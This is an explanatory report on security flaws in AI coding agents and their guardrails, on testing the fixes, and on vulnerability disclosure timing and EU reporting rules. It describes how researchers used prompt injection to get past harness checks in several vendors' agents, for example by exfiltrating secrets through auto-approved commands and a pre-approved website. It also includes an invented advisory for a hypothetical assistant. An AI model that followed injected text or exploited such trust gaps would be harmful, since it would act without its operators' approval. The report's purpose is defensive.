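The best repair for the assistant is to both enforce approval in code and narrow the token's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that deterministic controls alone may make a system less useful than its developers want, and suggests adding classifiers that flag attacks. A classifier could reduce the number of hostile tickets that reach the assistant, but the approval step should work without it.

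### Novee's findings at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Meged tested coding agents from three companies on the companies' own repositories, using the default configurations, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He argues that prompt injection was only the delivery method, and that in each case the harness classified something as safe at one stage and a later stage relied on that classification where it no longer held. Novee builds agents for automated security testing, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but the vendors' fixes largely support his diagnosis.

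Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's agent, each after the company had patched the one before, according to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. The first got past 23 checks on commands. After Anthropic removed the agent's general access to the command line, Meged extracted secrets through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. The last flaw was in a list of approved websites. Anthropic paid bounties across the rounds.

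Anthropic's advisory for the last flaw, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), says Claude Code had pre-approved an entire website, including areas where outsiders can publish. Requests to those areas needed no permission and bypassed the operator's tool restrictions, so a hijacked agent could use them to leak data. The advisory credits Novee and lists version 2.1.163 as the fix. GitLab rates the severity 6.5 under CVSS 3.1, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it 6.0 under version 4.0.

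Google's advisory for its coding agent Gemini CLI has a severity of 10.0, the maximum. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two repairs. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it used to trust the folder it was working in and load settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the contents. It now requires the operator to declare the folder trusted. Gemini CLI also now enforces the operator's detailed list of permitted commands in a mode that used to ignore it.

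Help Net Security quotes Meged as saying that Google called this an "Update to the Trust Model", a name he prefers because it identifies the problem as structural. OSV's copy has a more conventional title about code execution through bypasses, but its text describes a change in what the software trusts. Google warned that the change would break some workflows and that others might fail silently until operators revised their lists.

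Part of the protection still depends on those operators. The advisory tells anyone who handles untrusted input to read Google's guidance, harden their workflows and then declare the folder trusted. An operator could skip the first two steps, and the workflow would load a stranger's settings again.

OpenAI's Codex ran in two stages that shared a workspace. An attacker could alter an instruction file during the first stage, and the second, which had more privileges, would trust it. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. These changes apply only to OpenAI's own repository, and *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

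### Paying for each bypass

Meged approves of the payments and says Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. He objects that a bounty treats each finding as an isolated bug. When one researcher repeatedly breaks the same boundary, paying for each bypass and closing each report implies that the company has solved the problem. He says he could also tell from each patch where the boundary had moved and where to look next. He would have the harness check trust again when it uses a command, file or website, instead of relying on an earlier label.

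Other researchers' work supports him, since several teams found different ways through the defences of the same product, Claude Code Action. Microsoft (2026) found another route to secrets in the action, through the tool that reads files, and CodeAnt AI's finding also concerned this action.

There is also a good case for quick, specific fixes. In January 2026, the researcher RyotaK reported that an attacker could take over vulnerable public repositories running the action by opening a single issue. Anthropic fixed the main bypass within four days and made further improvements through the spring, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's own repository for the action used the same workflow, so malicious code could have spread from there to other projects. Waiting for a redesign would have left these repositories and projects exposed for longer.

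Redesigns have drawbacks too. They can break users' workflows, as Google warned, and some users may postpone the update. Redesigns also don't fix every related system. Lisichkin reported the ADK flaw on 2 June, 39 days after Google published its Gemini CLI advisory, and the powerful agent in the ADK repository ran on Gemini CLI.

Companies should pay for each valid bypass report and fix the flaw quickly. After a second bypass of the same boundary, they should also open a design review with its own owner and deadline, and keep it open when they close the individual reports. They could pay an extra bounty for identifying the shared cause, so a researcher who finds it has less reason to report each bypass separately.

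### A retest plan for the deployment assistant

Someone who did not write the fix should test it, because its author will tend to check the cases they already had in mind. The person who found the flaw has offered to help.

| Test | What to do | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Submit the finder's ticket to the old and new versions, then send the recorded request directly to each harness | The old version makes unapproved changes, and the new one holds every request |
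| Variants | Try other settings, models and forms of false approval; alter a change after approval; use one approval twice | No change goes through without its own valid approval |
| Other routes | Test every function, plugin and scheduled job that can change the servers | Each one enforces approval |
| Legitimate use | Submit ordinary tickets, then approve some proposals and refuse others | The harness applies each approved change once, exactly as shown, and no refused change |
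| Old credentials | Present each revoked credential to every system that used to accept it | Every system refuses it |

Testing the old version as well checks whether the test still works. If the ticket fails on both versions, the tester may have set up the copy incorrectly, and can't tell from the result whether the repair works.

To find other routes, the maintainers should list everything that can use the token or call the function that applies changes. They should repeat this whenever they add automation. Over the weekend after Lisichkin's initial discovery, the ADK project added an agent workflow that opened a second route. The workflow's safety check examined the agent's commands but not the files the agent wrote.

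Tests of legitimate use catch a repair that stops the attack by blocking everything. Saboo and Dong's sample test suite includes a valid refund that must go through and three inputs that the software must block.

To check that the old token has been revoked, the tester should use it to make a harmless request, such as reading one setting. Cline relied on a management page instead and missed the token it needed to revoke. The tester should also confirm that the new token has narrower permissions by using it to try to change a setting that should be off limits.

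### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose the finder's ticket changed the server in 13 of 20 attempts before the fix, and in none of 20 attempts when the maintainers submit it to the new version. If its success rate were still 65% and the attempts were independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. The fix has clearly reduced the ticket's success rate, but the ticket could still work occasionally.

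If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 60 failures leave room for a success rate of 4.9%, which is still dangerous when an attacker can keep submitting tickets.

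More attempts narrow this range only for the ticket under test. They don't measure how often a new ticket would succeed, and an attacker will write a new one, as Lisichkin did when his first attempts failed, or look for another route, as Meged did after each patch.

Confidence in the repair has to come mainly from the code. The maintainers should be able to show that every route to the servers passes through one check, that the check accepts only approvals from the approval screen, and that it compares the approved change with the one about to happen. Tests can reveal mistakes in that reasoning. If the repair is only a new prompt, the maintainers can't show any of this, and their only evidence is that their test attacks failed.

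### Restoring service

A company can restore automatic changes once the new version has passed all five tests and the old credentials no longer work. It should begin with settings where a failed repair would do little harm, such as upload limits. It should also set an alert for any server change without a matching approval. Employees should remain ready to make changes by hand for the first few weeks.

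The maintainers should add the retest cases to the automated tests that run before each release. Saboo and Dong recommend such tests because a new prompt or model can weaken a guardrail without anyone intending it. Companies that switch models between releases should run the tests themselves before the new model goes live.

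## Deciding when to publish and what to say

Once the fix for the deployment assistant has passed its tests, the maintainers can release it and publish an advisory. If the fix is late, the finder has to decide how long to wait. Under the project's model policy, a finder who sent the sample report on 2 November 2026 could publish 90 days later, on 31 January 2027, if there was still no fix. But many finders work for companies with their own rules, which vary widely.

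### What four companies promise

An outbound disclosure policy governs how an organisation reports flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* both cover flaws that AI tools find. OpenAI's policy also covers flaws that its staff find by hand or come across while using a product. Anthropic's policy applies to open-source software and to closed-source software that the company is authorised to study.

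Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and Mindgard write mainly about flaws in AI products. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a section on how repairs to AI systems differ from ordinary patches.

The two groups overlap. If Claude found the bypass by reading the assistant's source code, Anthropic's policy would apply, because the assistant is open-source software. A different Anthropic policy would apply if an outsider reported a bypass in Claude Code to Anthropic.

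| Company | Deadline | Extension | Active exploitation | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Not needed | May publish without consent | May publish, or tell a coordinator or government agency |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for Critical and High flaws and 45 for others, or the release of a patch if sooner | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
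| Zenity | 90 days, or the release of a fix if sooner | At its discretion | No specific rule, but it may depart from the 90 days in users' interests | Tries again after 15 days, and may publish at 90 |
| Mindgard | 90 days in one passage, 30 in another | Usually up to 30 days, renewable | May issue limited defensive guidance before day 30 | May involve a coordinator after three attempts over at least 30 days, then moves to publish |

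OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company sets no deadline because it expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to repair well. This helps maintainers, but users have no date by which they will learn of a flaw. OpenAI also reserves the right to publish when it thinks a maintainer has not been diligent, so maintainers cannot be sure how much time they have.

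Anthropic announced its shorter disclosure deadlines on 16 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, and reports made before January keep the old limit of 90 days. For reports made from January, the company will also wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45.

The introduction to Mindgard's policy sets a 90-day deadline, but the detailed timeline has the company publishing 30 days after its first report. In 2025, Mindgard published its findings on Cline 83 days after reporting them. A maintainer who hears from Mindgard should ask on the first day which deadline applies.

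Zenity will not use a reporting channel that requires a non-disclosure agreement. This lets it enforce its deadline, which a finder who has signed away the right to publish cannot do.

### Publishing on a fixed date, whether or not a fix exists

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, has adopted the strictest approach. The team's *90+30 policy* used to give a vendor 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. Under the replacement policy, "Full X", the team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, even if there is no fix. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), X is now 90 and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

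| Vendor releases a fix on | Details public under 90+30 | Under Full 90 | Under Full 60 | Under Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that fixes a flaw quickly gets more time before publication than it used to. From 2028, if a vendor takes 47 days to fix a flaw, the details will be published 17 days before the fix.

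Project Zero ignores the state of the repair partly because it found that state hard to judge. Staff sometimes exchanged several rounds of messages with a vendor over whether one bug was fixed, and vendors have begun to use remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the affected code. Repairs to AI products are even harder to judge. Mindgard assesses how robust a mitigation is, and may not accept one that an attacker can defeat by rewording a prompt. Without a fixed publication date, Mindgard and the assistant's maintainers could argue for weeks over whether changing only the system prompt had repaired the flaw.

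Project Zero also ignores severity when setting deadlines, because severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives less time to fix serious flaws, which is more useful to a small project because it can then repair the worst flaw first. Vendors had warned Project Zero that a harsh uniform deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others.

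There are few exceptions. Actively exploited flaws come under another Google policy, vendors can ask for earlier publication, and Project Zero may publish its own details once others have published theirs. Hardware flaws may still get extra time.

### The cohttp case

The other reason for shorter deadlines is that AI tools may be making secrecy less effective. An often-cited case from August 2026 concerns cohttp, a library for serving and requesting web pages in the OCaml programming language. A flaw in cohttp could let outsiders read files beyond the folder that a server was meant to publish. The flaw had nothing to do with AI agents, but the library's maintainers faced the same problem of timing.

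| Date in August 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The finder reports the flaw privately |
| 14 | The developers post a repair in public for review |
| 20 | They release version 6.3.0 and an advisory |
| 29 | The CVE record appears |

The first three dates come from OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the official advisory, and the last from OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

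Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge, helped write and review the fix. Quoted in Willison (2026), he says he would normally consider a release within a week or two reasonable. This time, "within about ten minutes", his website was receiving requests probing for this type of flaw. He concludes that automated programs watch public repositories.

Madhavapeddy saw the probes, but he inferred their connection to the repair. Scanners have tried such requests against websites for many years, so some could have arrived by coincidence, and a probe is not a successful attack. He also tested the idea with his own AI agents and found that a slight hint could be enough for them to locate a bug. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could do the same, so one company's restrictions on its model offer little protection.

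Whatever caused the probes, the fix was public for six days before it appeared in a release. During that time, anyone who read the code could see the flaw, but users had no advisory. The developers could have worked in a private copy and published the fix, the release and the advisory together. They would have given up public comment, but the advisory credits only four reviewers, few enough to work in private.

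Some users had to wait even longer. After the CVE record appeared, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* entry still listed all cohttp packages in that Linux distribution as vulnerable.

### The case for shorter embargoes

Other incidents support Madhavapeddy's concern. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a serious flaw in an online store in April 2026 and was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

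The same article covers Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated a five-day embargo, but it lasted only hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Accounts differ on why that embargo failed. According to The Decoder, other people had independently found the same class of flaw. jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, says that Kim followed the usual practice in Linux networking, posting the fix publicly but explaining its importance only to a closed list, and that someone who noticed the fix worked out what it meant and said so publicly. If this second account is right, the flaw leaked through the public fix rather than the private report.

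Project Zero argues that both kinds of secrecy now protect users less, because attackers are more likely to find a flaw during the embargo and can use the patch to locate it once the patch is out. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is seeing more cases of several parties finding the same bug. Anthropic sells models that can find and repair flaws, so it benefits if people believe repairs can keep pace, but Anand's ten predecessors suggest the problem is real.

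Short deadlines put pressure on users as well as maintainers. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine (*Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*) that organisations that install patches once a month can no longer keep up with disclosure.

### The case for keeping them

A deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to write patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some reports were presumably recent, and some projects may have patched flaws without telling Anthropic, but thousands could still be unpatched. Anthropic has given maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that had passed the old deadline.

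Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. In comments that Willison quotes, he says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention, so he couldn't ignore the reports. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro, warns that maintainers under this pressure will eventually burn out and give up. The vendors that Project Zero consulted similarly warned that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

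CERT/CC's objection to publishing a flaw that has no remedy still holds, because even if ten people know about the flaw, thousands more may not.

The evidence against secrecy is strongest for the period after a fix becomes visible. Research from 2006 found that attacks spiked when a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, and AI tools have since shortened the work of turning a patch into an attack. Maintainers should therefore treat making a fix public as publishing the flaw. If they release the fix quietly and wait weeks to issue an advisory, attackers can exploit the flaw before users know about it.

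Before that point, the value of an embargo depends on how many other people are searching the same code, which is usually many for a popular open-source library and few for a company's private configuration. An embargo of several weeks still makes sense for most flaws while somebody is working on a fix. An embargo of several months is now hard to justify without an unusual reason, such as having to change hardware or a standard that many products share.

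Flaws in guardrails are easier to publish early than most other flaws, because companies can often protect themselves before a fix exists by revoking the agent's token. Users of a flawed web server library often have to wait for the fix.

A reporter can also disclose that a flaw exists without giving technical details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would do this about a week after each report, naming the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Companies that build on the product would then know that a repair was coming. But Madhavapeddy's experiments suggest that even this could help an attacker. A notice about the deployment assistant would direct everyone to its approval step, though a notice about a large operating system reveals little.

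### Three publication decisions

In general, a fixed publication deadline is appropriate if the maintainer is slow or silent, and an extension is appropriate if they are testing a repair. Publishing early makes sense if attacks have begun and users can protect themselves. The timing also depends on who has to act once a repair exists.

*A hosted service.* Suppose a company runs the deployment assistant as an online service for all its customers. It can repair everyone's copy at once, so 30 days is a reasonable deadline. After the repair, the finder can publish full details promptly, provided no one else runs the same code. If the company has to retrain a model, it may need an extension. Mindgard takes retraining time into account when a vendor uses interim defences such as filters, but the finder could go further and ask this company to have a person approve every change until the retraining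 is done. If attackers are already using the flaw and the company won't switch off automatic changes, the finder should warn the company's customers early. Even after a quick repair, the company should publish an advisory, because customers need to check what the assistant changed before the repair.

*Software that users must update.* This case applies to the assistant. The maintainers should publish the repair, the new version and the advisory within the same hour. If they have a working repair on the deadline but need to finish testing it, waiting an extra 14 days, as Anthropic allows, does little harm. After publication, the finder should withhold the test ticket for about 30 days. Companies don't need the ticket's text to install an update or search their logs, so withholding it does them no harm and may slow down less capable attackers. Project Zero would object that attackers can learn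 enough from the patch, and a capable attacker probably could. If attacks begin before the repair is ready, the maintainers should immediately tell everyone to revoke the token.

Suppose the assistant's manual contained an unsafe example configuration that skipped approval for "minor" changes, including changes to login checks, and hundreds of projects copied it. Correcting the manual would leave the copies unchanged, and no one has a list of their owners. When a pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer information and support before publication. That is practical for a few dozen known projects, but with hundreds, the secret would soon leak and many owners would never reply.

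The finder and the maintainers should warn the most exposed projects first, then publish on a fixed date about two weeks later, even if some owners have not responded. By then, the maintainers should have a new version that refuses the unsafe setting. The advisory must quote the setting exactly because owners have no other way to recognise their own copies, even though attackers can search for it too.

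### What an advisory must say

An advisory should let a company work out whether it is affected, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and what to do next. Most details that only an attacker needs can be published later.

| Subject | Publish with the fixed version | Can wait until users have updated |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions and settings | The first and last affected versions, and the settings that expose the flaw | Nothing |
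| Failed guardrail | The promise that the software did not keep | The form of input that got past the check |
| Possible live changes | The worst change an attacker could make | A demonstration of that change |
| Signs of misuse | The log entries to look for, and how far back to search | Nothing |
| Remedy | The fixed version, a temporary measure, and any credentials to replace | Nothing |
| Credit | The finder, and others who helped if they agree | The finder's full account of the research |

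Fixing a flaw often takes more than an upgrade. The announcement *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* tells developers whose servers use parts of a web address to decide access that they must also call a new function. The new version does not call it by default because existing programs may depend on the old behaviour. A developer who read only "please upgrade" could have left a server exposed.

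A flaw's effects can depend on the operating system. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-612* concerns a web library for the Julia programming language and lists a further effect that occurs only on Windows. It credits Anthropic's disclosure programme with the report. The cohttp advisory gives credit by role, naming the reporter, the people who wrote and reviewed the fix, and the coordinator. The reporter, Sapphire Livingstone, appears twice because she also worked on the fix.

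The cohttp advisory also includes an example of a malicious request. Attackers could already learn most of what it showed from the public fix, but it would have been better to leave the example out while Debian's users had no update.

Maintainers should not wait for a CVE identifier before publishing an advisory. Craig-Wood says GitHub used to assign identifiers in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August 2026, so he released fixed versions with a note that the identifier was pending.

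The advisory below is an invented example for the deployment assistant.

> *Title.* A customer's ticket can change server settings without an employee's approval
>
> *Severity.* High, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N). The score assumes the token that the installation guide recommends, which cannot change login checks. If your token can, treat the flaw as Critical. The maintainers have requested a CVE identifier.
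>
> *Affected versions and settings.* Versions 3.2.0 to 3.4.1 are affected, whichever model they use, if the assistant can read tickets and holds a token that your servers accept. Approval settings do not prevent the flaw.
>
> *What failed.* The assistant could treat the contents of a ticket as approval, which it should never do.
>
> *What an attacker could change.* Anyone who could submit a ticket could change any server setting that the token allows the assistant to change. The change would remain after a restart, and the assistant would not raise an alert.
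>
> *Signs of misuse.* Search the harness log for approved changes without an employee's name since the day you installed an affected version. Compare the log with your servers' own records. As of 24 November 2026, the maintainers knew of no attacks.
>
> *What to do.* Make your servers reject the assistant's token now, and copy your logs to separate storage. Install version 3.4.2, then replace the token and every other secret the assistant could read. Reverse any change that nobody approved.
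>
> *Credit.* The maintainers thank the finder, who reported the flaw on 2 November 2026 and tested the fix.
>
> *Further details.* The maintainers and the finder will publish a technical account on 24 December 2026.

If the maintainers never reply, the finder has to write the notice alone. Zenity's practice is a good model. It publishes its findings with a summary of its attempts to reach the vendor, and is willing to include a comment from a vendor that disputes the findings. The finder can leave out the test ticket and still describe how to revoke the token.

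### Reporting attacks to European authorities

If someone exploits a flaw, the software's maker may have to tell the authorities before the public. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The law covers most software and hardware that connects to other devices or networks. It applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, and the reporting duty includes products that were already on the market.

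| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file these reports on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to both ENISA and a national incident response team. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

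A private report of a flaw does not by itself trigger the reporting deadline. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. The sample report would not qualify, because the finder tested only their own installation. A company's log showing that a stranger's ticket had switched off a login check probably would qualify. If a model's mistake caused the same change, there would be no malicious actor, but the manufacturer would still need to consider whether it was a severe incident.

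The notification goes to the authorities, although Brombach calls it a public report. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the platform protects confidentiality, and that in exceptional circumstances the national team can delay sharing the information with other countries. A manufacturer can therefore meet the 24-hour deadline without publishing technical details. But it also has to tell the affected users, so it can't keep the flaw secret for long.

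The law covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026). Volunteers who publish the deployment assistant's open-source code without any commercial activity therefore probably have no duty to report. A company that sells a product containing that code is a manufacturer and must report. If a company offers the assistant only as an online service, the law may not cover it. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside the law unless a product depends on them to perform one of its functions, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

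The law also covers open-source software stewards: organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. ENISA says stewards must report to the extent they are involved in developing a product, but gives no separate starting date for them. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the date as 11 December 2027. This is probably right, because Mondaq lists only the manufacturers' reporting rules and the rules on assessment bodies as applying earlier. A foundation that supports a widely used agent should still confirm its position with its national response team before an attack, since 24 hours is too short to settle a legal question.

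Manufacturers should also prepare, because they need an account and a named representative on the platform. They must choose the correct national team, usually the one in the country where they make most decisions about their products' security. If they choose the wrong one, they may have to submit the notification again.
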